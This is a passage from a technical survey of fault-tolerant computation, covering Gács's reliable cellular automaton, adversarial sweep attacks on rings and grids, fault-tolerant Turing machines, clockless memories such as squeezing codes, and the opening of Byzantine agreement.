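Gács proved that for small enough ε, the probability that the faults in one such area are not k-sparse is at most about ε raised to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹. For k from 1 to 4, this gives ε, ε², ε⁴ and ε⁸. The exponent doubles with each level because a failure at one level requires two separate failures at the level below.

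This argument needs the faults to be rare and not too strongly correlated, but it doesn't restrict what they do. The 1986 theorem assumes only ε-bounded noise. The 2001 paper applies a similar bound at every step, so that whatever has happened so far, the probability that k given cells all suffer faults at the next step is at most εᵏ. Gács describes such noise as the work of an adversary trying to defeat the theorem, limited only by these inequalities. The adversary can choose any values for the faulty cells and can react to the past, but it can never guarantee a fault at a particular place.

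### What the proof cost

Kurdyumov outlined a hierarchical automaton of this kind in a short 1978 paper. According to Gács, the outline was too tentative for most researchers to take seriously. Gács's own 1986 paper is 64 pages long. Near the beginning, he hopes that readers now expect a complicated construction and proof, then warns that "the complexity of the proof goes beyond these expectations".

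The 2001 paper is 223 pages long. It gives the proof a clearer structure and removes the earlier version's requirement that the cells share a common clock. It also shows that the automaton can start with all cells in the same state and build the hierarchy by itself if it has to remember only a constant amount of information. Gács thanks the mathematician Robert Solovay for reading parts of the paper and "finding important errors". Gray, who proved the theorem on monotone rules, was a referee. He revealed his identity to Gács so that they could discuss the paper in detail, and he wrote a 44-page reader's guide that appeared in the same volume. Gács posted a further expanded version in 2024.

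The size of the automaton long discouraged attempts to run it. In 2024, researchers reported progress on simulating a simplified version that Gray had described in his guide. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) gives 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, states per cell for the automaton of 2001, while the simulated version has 2²⁹³. The 2011 figure is hard to reconcile with the design, since it allows only 18 bits per cell. An address in a colony of 100 cells takes seven bits and an age of up to 1,000 takes ten, so one bit would remain for the information, the messages and the computation. In his retrospective, Gács says only that the cells have a very large number of states.

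Later papers treat the conjecture as refuted. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) does so, but calls the construction very complex and refers readers to Gray's guide. Toom was not satisfied with such a complicated answer and explored alternative models, including some whose cells hold real numbers. Gács still describes finding a simpler example as an open challenge.

### An automaton that forgets when noise is rare

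An automaton can remember at one noise level and forget at a lower one. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä constructed an example in *A Perturbed Cellular Automaton with Two Phase Transitions for the Ergodicity* (2026, first posted in 2025). They use the statement of Gács's theorem but not the details of its proof.

Their automaton has two layers. The first runs Gács's automaton. In the second, every cell has a counter that goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after k steps. Each time the counter returns to 0, it resets the cell's state in the first layer to a fixed symbol, which acts as a built-in fault. If neighbouring counters return to 0 at different times, these faults are scattered, and Gács's automaton can repair them.

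Noise can also create arrows in the second layer. An arrow moves right one cell per step for a limited time and synchronises the counters it passes. Once more than k neighbouring counters agree, the whole block resets simultaneously every k steps. Information moves at most one cell per step, so it cannot cross the block between resets, which cuts the first layer in two.

When noise is very rare, arrows usually travel undisturbed and the synchronised blocks last a long time. Marsan and colleagues proved that the automaton then forgets its starting state. At a certain higher noise rate, further noise breaks up the blocks quickly enough to keep the resets scattered, and the automaton remembers. At rates close to 1, it forgets again, as every cellular automaton does.

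The example is purely theoretical. In the proof, the automaton remembers at a fault rate of 1/ln ln ln k, so a rate of 1% would require k to be e^(e^(e^100)). The example also leaves open how Gács's own automaton behaves at intermediate fault rates, since the theorem covers only sufficiently low ones. But it shows that the arrangement of faults can matter more than their number. Here the rule turns isolated faults into coordinated damage, which an adversary who chooses the faults can produce directly.

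### A few chosen cells per step

Suppose a ring of n cells stores one bit, and each cell reads itself and the r cells on each side. If an adversary may set 2(r + 1) cells to states of its choice after every update, it can replace the stored bit in about n/2 steps, whatever the rule, the number of states or the encoding of the bit.

Say the ring stores 0. The adversary works out how the ring would have behaved, step by step, if it had stored 1 and suffered no faults. It then creates a region in which every cell is in exactly the state it would have in that other run, and enlarges the region at every step. For r = 1, the start of the attack on a ring of 12 cells looks like this:

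```
after first attack     0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
after next update      0 0 0 ? ? 1 1 ? ? 0 0 0
after second attack    0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
```

Here a cell marked 0 or 1 is in the state it would have if the ring had stored that bit. These states may be complicated and may change at every step. A question mark stands for a cell that read both kinds of cell, so its new state depends on the rule.

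In general, a cell in the region at least r places from both ends reads only cells in the region, so it moves to its correct next state in the other run without the adversary's help. Only the r cells at each end may go wrong. The adversary sets these 2r cells to the right states and adds one more cell at each end, setting 2(r + 1) cells in all. The region starts with 2r + 2 cells and grows by two per step, so it has 2r + 2t cells after t attacks. If n is even, it covers the ring after n/2 − r attacks.

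From then on, the ring is in the same configuration as if it had stored 1 from the start. Even if the adversary then stops, no decoder can recover the 0, even by examining the whole ring. If the adversary can set only 2r + 1 cells per step, the region grows by one cell per step and the attack takes about n steps.

The same method can replace one input of a computation with another if the computation lasts long enough. Random choices in the rule don't help if the adversary sees them as they occur, because the adversary can use the same choices when it computes the other run.

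Each of Gács's cells reads one neighbour on either side, so an adversary that chooses four cells per step can maintain a region storing the wrong bit. The hierarchy cannot correct the region because its interior is consistent: every address and age is right, and the votes and every level of the hierarchy work as they would if the ring had stored 1. The only inconsistencies are at the two ends, and the adversary overwrites them before they can spread inwards.

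In the 1986 proof, a level of the hierarchy can handle a burst of faults because the burst ends and the repairs take place in the quiet period that follows. The faults in this attack continue at every step, so no level can handle them as a burst. No isolated box contains them until the attack is over, and by then the whole ring has changed. On an infinite line, the changed region would never cover everything, and if the adversary stopped, some level would be large enough to handle the entire attack as one burst.

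For r = 1, the bit becomes unrecoverable in half the time. Four cells per step are enough to overwrite every cell marked with a question mark, so the cells outside the region stay exactly as they would be with 0 stored. After about n/4 steps, half the ring matches the run with 0 stored and the other half matches the run with 1 stored. An adversary who started from a stored 1 and grew the opposite region could have produced the same configuration, so any decoder must be wrong in one of the two cases.

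An automaton that withstands random faults in any cell may still fail against a few chosen faults per step. Gács states that the finite versions of his automaton keep their bit for a time that grows exponentially with the number of cells. Suppose the automaton tolerates a fault rate of 10⁻¹². A ring of 10¹⁴ cells then keeps its bit for an exponentially long time despite about 100 random faults per step. An adversary who corrupts four chosen cells per step, however, erases the bit in about 5 × 10¹³ steps.

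Majority voting withstands chosen faults almost as well as any rule on a line can. If each cell takes the majority of the 2r + 1 cells it reads, the ring withstands r chosen flips per step forever, for the same reason as the nine-cell memory. No rule withstands 2r + 1 chosen cells per step, so the only open question is whether some rule withstands between r + 1 and 2r. For r = 1, the three-cell majority withstands one chosen flip per step on a ring of any size, although it loses what it stores under random noise, however rare. Only the case of two chosen cells per step remains open.

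The closest published work to this sweep is by Marsan and colleagues, who argue that resetting a wide enough block of cells all at once stops every flow of information. The sweep doesn't need to block the whole region, because controlling the two ends is enough.

### How the limit depends on the wiring

The adversary needs to change only a few cells per step because a region on a ring has only two ends, however large it is. On an N × N grid with wrapped edges, the adversary can use a band of complete columns instead of a stretch of cells. If each cell reads up to r cells away in each direction, the r columns at each edge of the band may go wrong. The adversary sets these and adds one more column on each side, which takes 2(r + 1)N cells per step. The band covers the grid after about N/2 steps.

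For a million cells with r = 1, the attack takes these numbers of cells and steps:

| Arrangement | Cells set per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 1,000,000 | 4 | 499,999 |
| Grid of 1,000 × 1,000 | 4,000 | 499 |
| Cube of 100 × 100 × 100 | 40,000 | 49 |

The total is about two million cell changes in each case, but the budget per step differs by a factor of 10,000. These numbers are limits on what any rule can withstand, and a particular rule may do much worse. Toom's rule on the same grid fails against two flips per step.

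The argument applies to any wiring. Suppose the cells in a set A match the other run now, and the adversary wants the cells in a set B to match it after the next update. It has to set only the cells in B that read at least one cell outside A. The sweep therefore requires setting few cells per step if the matching set can grow from empty to the whole machine without many such cells at any step, as it can on a line.

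Long-range connections prevent this. In the earlier memory of 1,000 cells with nine randomly chosen inputs each, suppose the adversary already controls half the cells and wants to keep them. The chance that all nine of a cell's inputs lie in that half is only 1 in 512. The adversary would have to set about 499 of the 500 cells again at every step, so sweeping through the memory would be almost no easier than replacing all of it at once.

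Gács objects to such wiring because, in a large machine, no arrangement in three-dimensional space can keep all the wires of an intricate circuit below a fixed length, and he considers it natural to assume that longer wires are more likely to fail. Cells that read only their neighbours don't need long wires, but they let an adversary take over the machine by controlling the boundary of a growing region.

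## A Turing machine whose steps can go wrong

Pippenger and McCann consider the Turing machine unsuitable for studying fault tolerance because one head cannot keep up with faults in every tape cell.

### Why one head cannot maintain a decaying tape

On a tape of a million cells with a fault rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 cells go wrong at every step, while the head can repair at most one.

A lower fault rate only raises the tape length at which faults accumulate faster than the machine can repair them. Suppose each cell flips with probability one in a million at every step. A cell that the head has not visited for ten million steps still holds its old bit with probability ½ + 10⁻⁹, which is practically a coin toss. The head can visit at most ten million cells in that time, so anything it wrote earlier and has not revisited is lost. Extra copies don't help, because the head has to refresh each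 of them. The machine can therefore use only some millions of cells, however long its tape is, and it can't carry out computations that need more.

A positive result about Turing machines thus has to assume that the unattended tape is protected. In his 1989 paper, Gacs conceded that problems about serial machines have less "ideological purity" for this reason, but he still considered one posed by the computer scientist Manuel Blum very challenging. Blum had asked whether a Turing machine can compute reliably if faults affect only its internal state and not its tape. Gacs expected an answer to need a construction like his one-dimensional automaton.

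### Faults in the machine's own actions

In 2021, Çapuni and Gács solved a somewhat harder version of Blum's problem. In their model, faults occur at times that are random and ε-bounded. A fault can change the machine's next state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves, but it cannot alter a cell away from the head or move the head by more than one cell. The theorem puts no other limit on what a faulty step does.

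A burst of ten faulty steps can spoil at most ten cells and displace the head by at most ten cells. The main problem comes afterwards, when the machine follows its transition table again but from the wrong state or position. Very rarely, a much longer burst rewrites a long stretch of tape, at worst leaving a plausible-looking computation there.

Çapuni and Gács describe how such a stretch can capture the head. Suppose it lies just to the right of the genuine computation, and its first cells look as if the head had reached them in normal operation. When the head is about to turn back at the end of the genuine computation, a short burst carries it across the border. Everything around the head is now consistent with the false computation, so the machine continues it. Much later, another short burst at the border can carry the head back. These traps can be nested, so that the head crosses the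 damaged area many times without fully repairing it.

### How the machine protects its work

The construction builds on an earlier machine from *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (Çapuni and Gács, 2012), which handles bursts of at most β faulty steps separated by long gaps. Its tape consists of colonies like those of Gács's automaton, each representing one tape cell of a simulated machine. To simulate one step, the head sweeps over the current colony and a neighbouring one, decodes their contents, computes the new symbols and moves to the colony where the simulated head should be next. Like the automaton, the machine does the main computation three times and takes a majority vote.

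Protecting the organisation of this work is harder. The cells again record their place in the colony and the stage of the work, but a fault in the machine's state could send the head far in the wrong direction, overwriting good colonies on the way. The head therefore makes frequent short zigzags to check whether the state and the nearby cells are consistent, and the machine starts a local repair if they are not. If bursts last at most ten steps, the 2012 machine goes back 220 cells and forward again for every 180 cells it advances, which takes 620 steps instead of 180.

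The 2021 machine must also withstand larger damage, because random faults eventually occur close together. If ε is 10⁻⁹ and the bursts have to be 100,000 steps apart, two faults come too close together about once in 10¹³ steps. The machine therefore uses a hierarchy of colonies like that of Gács's automaton, and the proof similarly sorts the faults into bursts of increasing size.

Çapuni and Gács added several features for this purpose:

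- If local repair fails, a rebuilding procedure restores the colony structure over a length of several colonies. It does not recover their information, which is left to the higher levels.
- If the head turns back at some cell, it has to go beyond that cell before it can turn there again. This stops the border of a false computation from serving as a turning point over and over, as the trap above requires.
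- If the computation isn't finished after a certain number of steps, the machine moves it up to the next level of the hierarchy. Longer computations thus get more protection.

One worry in the LessWrong thread was that a corrupted program on a Turing machine's tape could loop forever and keep the intact copies from producing an answer. The proof rules this out by showing that, at every level, the head leaves any small area within a bounded time as long as no new burst of that level's size occurs. If the head passes over a damaged area often enough, it restores order there, and the number of passes needed grows only in proportion to the level.

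The simulation program is safe from errors because it is in the transition table. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) instead allows errors, up to a fixed total, in the tape squares that describe a universal machine's program.

### What the theorem guarantees

For any Turing machine G, the theorem provides a machine M₁ that simulates G for computations of any length, as long as the constant fault rate ε is low enough. The input must first be encoded with an error-correcting code, since otherwise a fault could destroy part of it at the first reading. The code depends on the input length n but not on the length of the computation, and its blocks are at most a power of log n in size.

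Suppose G writes its answer, a single symbol, at step t. At any given time later than

t · (log t)^(α log log log t),

where α is a constant, cell 0 of M₁ shows this answer with probability at least 1 − O(ε). The possible error is thus at most a constant times ε, however long the computation takes. The proof adds up the chances of a harmful burst at every level. The bound on the chance that a burst of level k hits a given area, of the size of one cell and one step at that level, is ε/2 for the first level and about 3 × 10⁻¹² ε for the tenth. It falls so quickly that the sum over all levels is still of order ε.

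The slowdown grows faster than any fixed power of log t but more slowly than any fixed power of t. Squaring the length of a computation adds only about four levels, but each level multiplies the running time by a factor that grows roughly as the ninth power of the level's number. Çapuni and Gács don't know how to reduce the slowdown significantly. The tape grows by a factor that is a power of log t, which they think a better code could reduce to a constant.

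### Why simulating a reliable automaton was not enough

The simpler plan, in which the head sweeps over the tape and simulates a reliable cellular automaton, does work on a circular tape if the designer knows in advance that the computation takes at most t steps. The tape has t cells, and the head moves right at every step, simulating one step of the automaton each time around the tape. A faulty action has much the same effect as a fault in one of the automaton's cells, so the machine is as reliable as the automaton, but it may need about t² steps.

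The Turing machine is also as vulnerable as the automaton. In the ring version of Gács's automaton, an adversary could erase a stored bit by corrupting four chosen cells per step. On a circular tape of a million cells, the equivalent attack is four well-timed faults in each round of a million steps.

Each length of computation needs a different circular tape, whereas an ordinary Turing machine uses the same table and an unlimited tape for all of them. On an ordinary tape, the head has to turn around at the ends of a growing area. Faults can make it turn too early, or a large disordered stretch can trap it. To prevent this, Çapuni and Gács would have had to recreate the hierarchy anyway.

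### Giving the adversary a budget

An adversary who can choose one faulty action per step makes robustness impossible for a Turing machine. The machine performs only one action per step, so the adversary can decide every action and the transition table never applies.

An adversary who controls every second step is still too powerful, because they can always reverse the head's last move. The head then never gets more than one cell away from its starting point, so it can't read the rest of the input.

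In 2012, Çapuni and Gács proved that for any machine M₂ and any β, they could construct a machine that simulates M₂ correctly with only a constant slowdown, despite bursts of faults. Each burst can have at most β faulty steps, and successive bursts must be at least V steps apart. The theorem makes no probabilistic assumptions about the faults, so an adversary may choose when they occur and what they do. The answer is correct once the simulation has had time to finish, provided that no faults occurred in the last V steps before it is read. The gap V grows as the square of β, so bursts ten times as long must be about a hundred times as far apart.

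The adversary proposed for Life, by contrast, can strike anywhere. The equivalent adversary for a Turing machine doesn't alter the head but can change any one tape cell before each step. No Turing machine with one head can withstand this adversary, whatever its transition table or data encoding.

Suppose the tape holds an encoding of x, and the adversary wants the machine to behave as if it held an encoding of y. Before each step, the adversary changes one cell to match what it would contain in the run on y. It chooses the cell under the head if that cell differs, and otherwise any other cell that differs. The head then reads the same symbol in the same state as in the run on y, so it writes the same symbol and makes the same move. No new differences appear, and every step removes one. If the two encodings differ in D cells, then after D steps the machine is in the configuration it would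 have reached from y.

This is the same sweeping attack as on the ring, but it needs only one change per step because only the head reads the tape.

### Life and Turing machines compared

A parallel machine can withstand the same adversary. The construction starts from any cellular automaton and replaces each cell with three copies. At every step, each copy takes the majority of the three copies of every cell it depends on and applies the original rule to the results. With one flip per step, at most one copy in the whole machine is wrong at a time, so every majority vote is correct and the next update corrects the error. The same design with 2k + 1 copies withstands k flips per step.

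If an adversary may change any one cell per step, the LessWrong suggestion is thus correct about Turing machines with one head, and correct that some cellular automata do better. But the automaton above makes repairs using a rule designed for that purpose, and nobody has shown that patterns in Life can make such repairs.

| Faults | Turing machine with one head | Automata with a rule made for repair | Life |
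|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in every cell at a low constant rate | Limited usable memory | Reliable computation | No robust computer known |
| Random, only in the machine's actions | Reliable computation | Same as above, since every cell acts | Same as above |
| Chosen, one cell anywhere per step | Cannot keep even one bit | Reliable computation | Not even a one-bit memory known |

The first two rows of the table differ only in whether the unattended tape decays, and this decides whether a Turing machine can compute reliably. Turing machines can therefore be robust, but only if their memory stays intact when nothing is maintaining it. The automata in the table don't need such a memory.

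The budget in the last row also affects the two kinds of machine differently. A Turing machine takes only one action per step, so one fault per step can corrupt every action, whereas in an automaton with a million cells it can corrupt only a millionth of them. When each action fails at random with the same small probability, both kinds of machine can compute reliably.

A machine that can simulate any computation isn't necessarily robust, even when faults affect only its actions. Çapuni and Gács consider the counter machine, which has an internal state and a few counters that go up or down by one. Two counters are enough for it to compute anything a Turing machine can. But if a fault can change the state and move any counter by one, they see no way for the machine to compute reliably in any reasonable sense.

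A counter machine with faults can at least store a little information. For example, it can have 20 counters, ten starting at 0 and ten at a large number. At each step, the machine adds one to every nonzero counter if exactly ten counters are at 0, and otherwise subtracts one from every nonzero counter. If a fault raises a counter from 0 to 1, the next step brings it back to 0 and lowers the large counters by only one. When faults are rare, the machine will probably remember forever which ten counters started at 0. There are 184,756 ways to choose them, so this stores about 17 bits. Çapuni and Gács suspect that this is close to the limit of what counter machines can do reliably, but they leave open how to state such a limit precisely and how to prove it.

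## Memories that work without a common clock

Most of the automata described so far update all their cells at the same instant. This requires a signal that reaches every cell and never fails, so the clock is one more part that the adversary cannot disrupt. Lake and Ro object to a common clock for this reason, and because every cell would need instant access to it, however far apart the cells are. Gács's automaton of 2001 works without a common clock but is enormously complicated. Since 2025, researchers have looked for simple rules that also work without one, at least for storing one bit under random faults.

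### What changes when cells update at random times

In asynchronous updating, each cell has its own random timer, which goes off on average once per unit of time. When it does, the cell applies the rule to its neighbours' current states. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, describe how to simulate this on a grid of N cells by dividing each unit of time into N substeps and updating one randomly chosen cell in each substep. In one unit of time, about 37% of the cells don't update, and about 26% update more than once.

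Toom's theorem assumes that every cell without a fault follows the rule at every step. A missed update can be counted as a fault if cells seldom miss one, but the theorem only covers rare faults, so it does not apply when 37% of the cells miss an update.

A small change to Toom's rule shows that a common clock can matter. In the changed rule, each cell takes the majority of its western, southern and south-western neighbours. With a clock, this is Toom's rule followed by a shift of the whole pattern one cell to the north-east, so it protects a bit equally well. The cells no longer shift together when the clock is removed. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, report that without a clock the changed rule fails to erode islands at a constant speed when the noise is biased.

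Toom's original rule works without a clock. Chakraborty and Lee credit the proof to Lawrence Gray, who published it in 1999. His method requires that, for any given states of its neighbours, a cell can change in only one direction. Toom's rule meets this condition. If a cell's northern and eastern neighbours are both 0, it can only change to 0, and if they differ, it keeps its value.

### A search by machine

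Pajouheshgar and colleagues searched for new memories among the rules in which each two-state cell reads the 3 × 3 block around it. The block has 2⁹ = 512 configurations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) rules. Rules drawn at random almost never work as memories.

For majority votes, they used a proof instead of a search. They showed that, with a clock, a vote among an odd number of cells in the block withstands weak noise unless the set of voters looks the same after a half-turn. The symmetric cross of five cells does look the same, but Toom's three cells don't. One new rule takes a vote among the northern, north-eastern, eastern, southern and western neighbours. In simulations without a clock, it tolerated noise of up to about 26%, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule. These figures are higher than the 5.3% given earlier because a fault here replaces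 a cell's value with a random one, which is right half the time. When every fault pushed towards the wrong value, the new rule's limit fell to about 4%.

To get beyond voting, they used a neural cellular automaton, in which a small neural network replaces the rule and computes the central cell's next value from the nine values in a block. During training, the cells could hold any real number. Each training example was a 64 × 64 grid that held one value everywhere except in large patches of the opposite value. Supplying these patches was faster than waiting for noise to produce them. The network ran for one to eight synchronous steps, with noise in up to 5% of the cells, and gradient descent then adjusted the network's weights to bring the grid closer to the original value. After 8,000 rounds, the researchers fed the network all 512 configurations of a block and recorded the sign of each output,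 which gave an ordinary two-state rule.

They did this 1,000 times from different random starting points, and 37 runs produced robust memories. None of the 37 rules is a majority vote, and none treats 0 and 1 alike. Six are not monotone, so Toom's theorem doesn't apply to them.

A memory is called robust here if the majority value on an L × L grid survives for a time that grows without limit as L grows, over a range of noise rates and biases. To measure this, Pajouheshgar and colleagues started from whichever uniform state was less stable, ran the rule for 5L steps and estimated the probability that the majority had flipped. In a good memory, this probability falls exponentially as L increases. The evidence comes from finite grids and limited times, and it concerns random faults rather than faults chosen by an adversary.

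In one experiment they changed random entries in the tables of several rules and used an easier test, counting a rule as a memory if it still shrank both kinds of island without noise. Three of the rules passed more than half the time until about 50 of their 512 entries had changed, which suggests that memories occupy sizeable regions of the space of rules. But shrinking islands without noise is not the same as robustness. Rule D, one of the 37, leaves small islands of one value untouched without noise. It keeps its bit only under moderate noise with a suitable bias, which makes these islands unstable.

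Although training always used a clock, all 37 rules continued to work in simulations without one. These rules may not be representative, because they came from a single training procedure, and the shifted version of Toom's rule shows that a clock can make a substantial difference to rules of this kind.

Conversely, some rules keep a bit only when their cells don't update together. Pajouheshgar and colleagues altered several of their rules so that a cell becomes 1 when its whole block is 0. With a common clock, a grid of 0s turns into a grid of 1s in one step, which loses the bit. Without one, the cells change one at a time, and nearby updates usually correct each change before it spreads.

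### Squeezing codes

Most of the rules from the search are hard to analyse because they exist only as tables of 512 entries. Lake, who also took part in the search, and Ro designed simpler ones by hand, which they call squeezing codes. One of these, R, is the rule mentioned earlier that flattens islands of 1s and narrows islands of 0s. Two kinds of step alternate:

- In an OR step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its western or eastern neighbour is 1.
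- In an AND step, a cell stays 1 only if its northern and southern neighbours are also 1.

Suppose the stored bit is 0 and a 3 × 3 block of cells is wrong:

```
start            OR               AND              OR               AND
0 0 1 1 1 0 0    0 1 1 1 1 1 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0    0 1 1 1 1 1 0    0 1 1 1 1 1 0    1 1 1 1 1 1 1    0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0    0 1 1 1 1 1 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0
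```

The first OR step increases the number of wrong cells from 9 to 15. The AND step then removes the top and bottom rows, because each has 0s on one side. The remaining row grows from five cells to seven, and the next AND step deletes it.

A tall, thin island can grow much larger before it disappears. After 50 steps, a column of 100 wrong cells has become a rectangle of 2,550 wrong cells, 51 wide and 50 high. But it loses two rows every two steps regardless of its width, so it is gone after 100 steps. Islands of 0s among 1s lose columns in the same way.

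With a common clock, this nearly proves that R is robust. A rule made only of ORs and ANDs is monotone, so an island of any shape disappears no later than the rectangle enclosing it would. R is therefore an eroder for both values, and Toom's theorem then implies that it is robust. Lake and Ro proved the same for three other codes, F, M and T, which differ in the neighbours they read.

The proof covers only random faults. An adversary who chooses the faults can defeat R on a wrapped N × N grid with two flips per step, as with Toom's rule. The adversary starts with two wrong cells, one above the other, and after every step adds one cell at each end of the column. An OR step leaves the column's height unchanged, and an AND step removes one cell from each end, so the column gains two cells every two steps. After about N steps, the column wraps around the grid and has no ends left to erode. The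 OR steps then widen it until it covers the grid, even if the adversary stops flipping cells.

To remove the clock, Lake and Ro let each cell update at random times and choose between OR and AND with equal probability. Here they had no proof, so they relied on simulations, with these results on the plane:

| Code | OR reads | AND reads | Noise tolerated without a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Itself, west, east | Itself, north, south | About 2.5% |
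| F | East, south-west | North-east, south | About 1.1% |
| M | East, north | East, south | About 0.3% |
| T | Itself, east, south | Itself, east, south | None |

The noise here is unbiased, and a fault again gives a cell a random value. R tolerates a fault rate of about 15% with a clock, so even the best of the four loses most of its noise tolerance without one.

T fails even without noise, with a small island becoming a disordered region that spreads across the whole grid. Lake and Ro also simulated intermediate cases, in which each cell updates with probability α at every step. Without noise, T removed islands when α was above about 0.385 and failed below that.

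Adding dimensions caused other failures. With a clock, squeezing codes work in two or more dimensions. Without one, R lost its memory in three and four dimensions, and none of the codes worked in any odd number of dimensions. This is unusual because order in physical systems generally becomes more stable as dimensions are added. A version of R whose cells ignore their own value appears to work in higher even dimensions, though it tolerates less noise there.

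Mean-field theory, which ignores correlations between cells, normally predicts too much order. But for the squeezing codes without a clock, it predicts no memory at any noise level, even on the plane, although simulations show one. When Lake and Ro included correlations between nearby cells, the calculation gave a limit for R of about 3%, close to the simulated value.

### A proof by comparing blocks

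Gray's theorem does not cover R, because under R the same surroundings can allow a cell to change in either direction. If a cell has a wrong neighbour to the west and a correct one to the north, an OR update can make it wrong and an AND update can make it right. Chakraborty and Lee found a proof that allows for such changes. They group cells and time into large blocks and show that, at this scale, the asynchronous rule does at least as well as a synchronous eroder, apart from rare failures.

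Again let the stored bit be 0. Because the rule is monotone, we only need to consider faults that turn cells into 1s. Chakraborty and Lee divide the grid into blocks H cells high and about H log H cells wide (500 cells for H = 100). They also divide time into periods of length proportional to H log H. A block counts as clean only if it contains no 1s.

The comparison rule acts on whole blocks, once per period. It makes a block clean if a certain strip of blocks directly above it is clean, or if the matching strip below it is. An island of unclean blocks therefore loses its top and bottom rows in every period. The rule is synchronous, monotone and an eroder, so Toom's theorem applies to it. The remaining step is to show that the actual cells almost always clean a block when the comparison rule would.

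They use a worst-case test for this. The strip above the block starts clean, every other cell in a surrounding buffer starts wrong, and all cells outside the buffer stay wrong permanently. The asynchronous rule then runs for one period without noise. If the block ends up clean, it would also end up clean on the real grid with the same update times, because every cell that is wrong on the real grid is also wrong in the test. The test can fail only because of unlucky update times.

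The row just below a clean row shows why such bad luck is rare. Every AND update in it resets a cell to 0, because the cell above is 0, while OR updates let errors spread between neighbours in the row. The row therefore behaves like an epidemic on a line, with AND updates as recoveries and OR updates as infections.

Mathematicians model such epidemics with the contact process, in which each infected site recovers at rate 1 and infects each healthy neighbour at rate λ. The infection dies out if λ is below a critical value, estimated numerically at about 1.649. In R with equal rates for OR and AND, errors spread no faster than in a contact process with λ = 1, so the row clears exponentially fast. The critical value is provably above 1, so this result doesn't depend on the estimate.

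Once the first row is clean, the next row is exposed and clears in the same way. Clearing all the rows in a block takes H stages, each with a length proportional to log H. During each stage, errors can enter from the sides, but they rarely get further than some multiple of log H. The total loss at the sides is proportional to H log H, so the blocks are wider than they are high and the clean strip has to extend beyond the block. The chance that the test fails goes to zero as H grows.

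Noise can also cause a failure, because a fault may occur in the buffer during the period. The chance of this is at most the noise rate times the number of cells in the buffer times the length of the period. Chakraborty and Lee therefore first choose H large enough to make timing failures rare, then choose a noise rate low enough for blocks of that size.

Failures of neighbouring blocks are not independent, since their buffers overlap and one fault can spoil several comparisons. But each buffer overlaps only a limited number of others, however large H is. Among any n comparisons, one can therefore pick at least n/c with separate buffers, where c is a fixed number. If each comparison fails with probability at most p, then

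P(all n fail) ≤ p^(n/c) = (p^(1/c))ⁿ.

This is the ε-bounded condition from the beginning of the report, with p^(1/c) in place of ε. Toom's theorem requires only this condition, so the blocks and the cells in them stay clean with high probability at all times.

In the simulations, R eventually lost its bit on every finite grid, but under weak noise its average lifetime grew roughly exponentially with the grid's side length. The proof covers an infinite grid for all time and noise with any bias, and it identifies the mechanism. It shows only that some noise rate above zero is tolerable, so the simulations are still needed for numerical estimates. The proof's condition on p is severe. If c were 100 and Toom's theorem needed p^(1/c) to be 10⁻¹⁰, p would have to be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

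### Unequal rates and a third dimension

The epidemic argument also shows that OR and AND updates need not occur at equal rates. A stored 0 is safe if OR updates are less than 1.649 times as frequent as AND updates, and a stored 1 is safe under the same condition with the roles swapped. R therefore keeps either bit under weak noise if the ratio of the two rates is between about 0.61 and 1.649.

In simulations without noise, a 60 × 60 square of wrong cells disappeared when the AND rate was 0.75 times the OR rate, and it spread indefinitely when the AND rate was half the OR rate. Chakraborty and Lee's theorem covers a ratio of 0.65, near the edge of its range, so R must tolerate some noise at that ratio. In their simulations there, however, the average lifetime of the memory fell when they enlarged the grid from 52 to 56 cells per side, and they plotted the tolerable noise as zero. The simulated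 noise was probably still too strong, or the grids too small, to show the tolerance.

They also designed a rule for the plane that works at any ratio, which they call the cross-gated process. It has two kinds of update:

- After an A update, a cell is 1 if its eastern neighbour is 1 or if its northern and southern neighbours are both 1.
- After a B update, a cell is 1 if its northern neighbour is 1 and at least one of its eastern and western neighbours is 1.

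In a row just below a clean row, an A update copies the eastern neighbour, which moves errors along the row without increasing their average number. A B update always gives 0. If B updates occur at rate b, the fraction of wrong cells in the row falls as e^(−bt), however often A updates occur. In simulations where B updates were 100 times rarer than A updates, a wrong square spread out and drifted west before it vanished. Exchanging 0 with 1 and north with east turns each kind of update into the other, so the proof also covers a stored 1. Chakraborty and Lee also proved that a three-dimensional version works for at least the range of ratios that their theorem gives for R on the plane.

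The epidemic argument also explains why R fails in three dimensions, where the rule has OR updates along two axes and AND updates along the third, all at rate 1. The exposed surface of an island is a plane instead of a row, and errors spread across it at a rate of at least ½ per wrong neighbour. On a plane, an epidemic can last forever if this rate is above about 0.41, so a single wrong cell has some fixed chance θ of starting an infection that never dies out.

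If faults occur at rate ε, Chakraborty and Lee show that a given cell is wrong at time t with probability at least

θ(1 − e^(−εt)).

This approaches θ however small ε is, so reducing the noise delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. With a common clock, the same three-dimensional rule is provably robust. The proof of failure requires the critical rate to be below ½, and the evidence for that is a numerical estimate.

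The evidence on how the remaining squeezing codes behave without a common clock still comes from simulation. Chakraborty and Lee do not treat F or M. Their criterion does not apply to T, but this does not prove that T fails, because the criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

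## Networks in which different members are corrupted each round

In a cellular automaton, a wrong cell shows the same state to every cell that reads it. A corrupted computer in a network can do more damage, because it can send different messages to different members. But every member of a small network can usually receive messages from every other, so an adversary can't take over by moving a boundary across the machine, as it can on a ring of cells.

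### Byzantine agreement

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commanding general who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. At most f of the n generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

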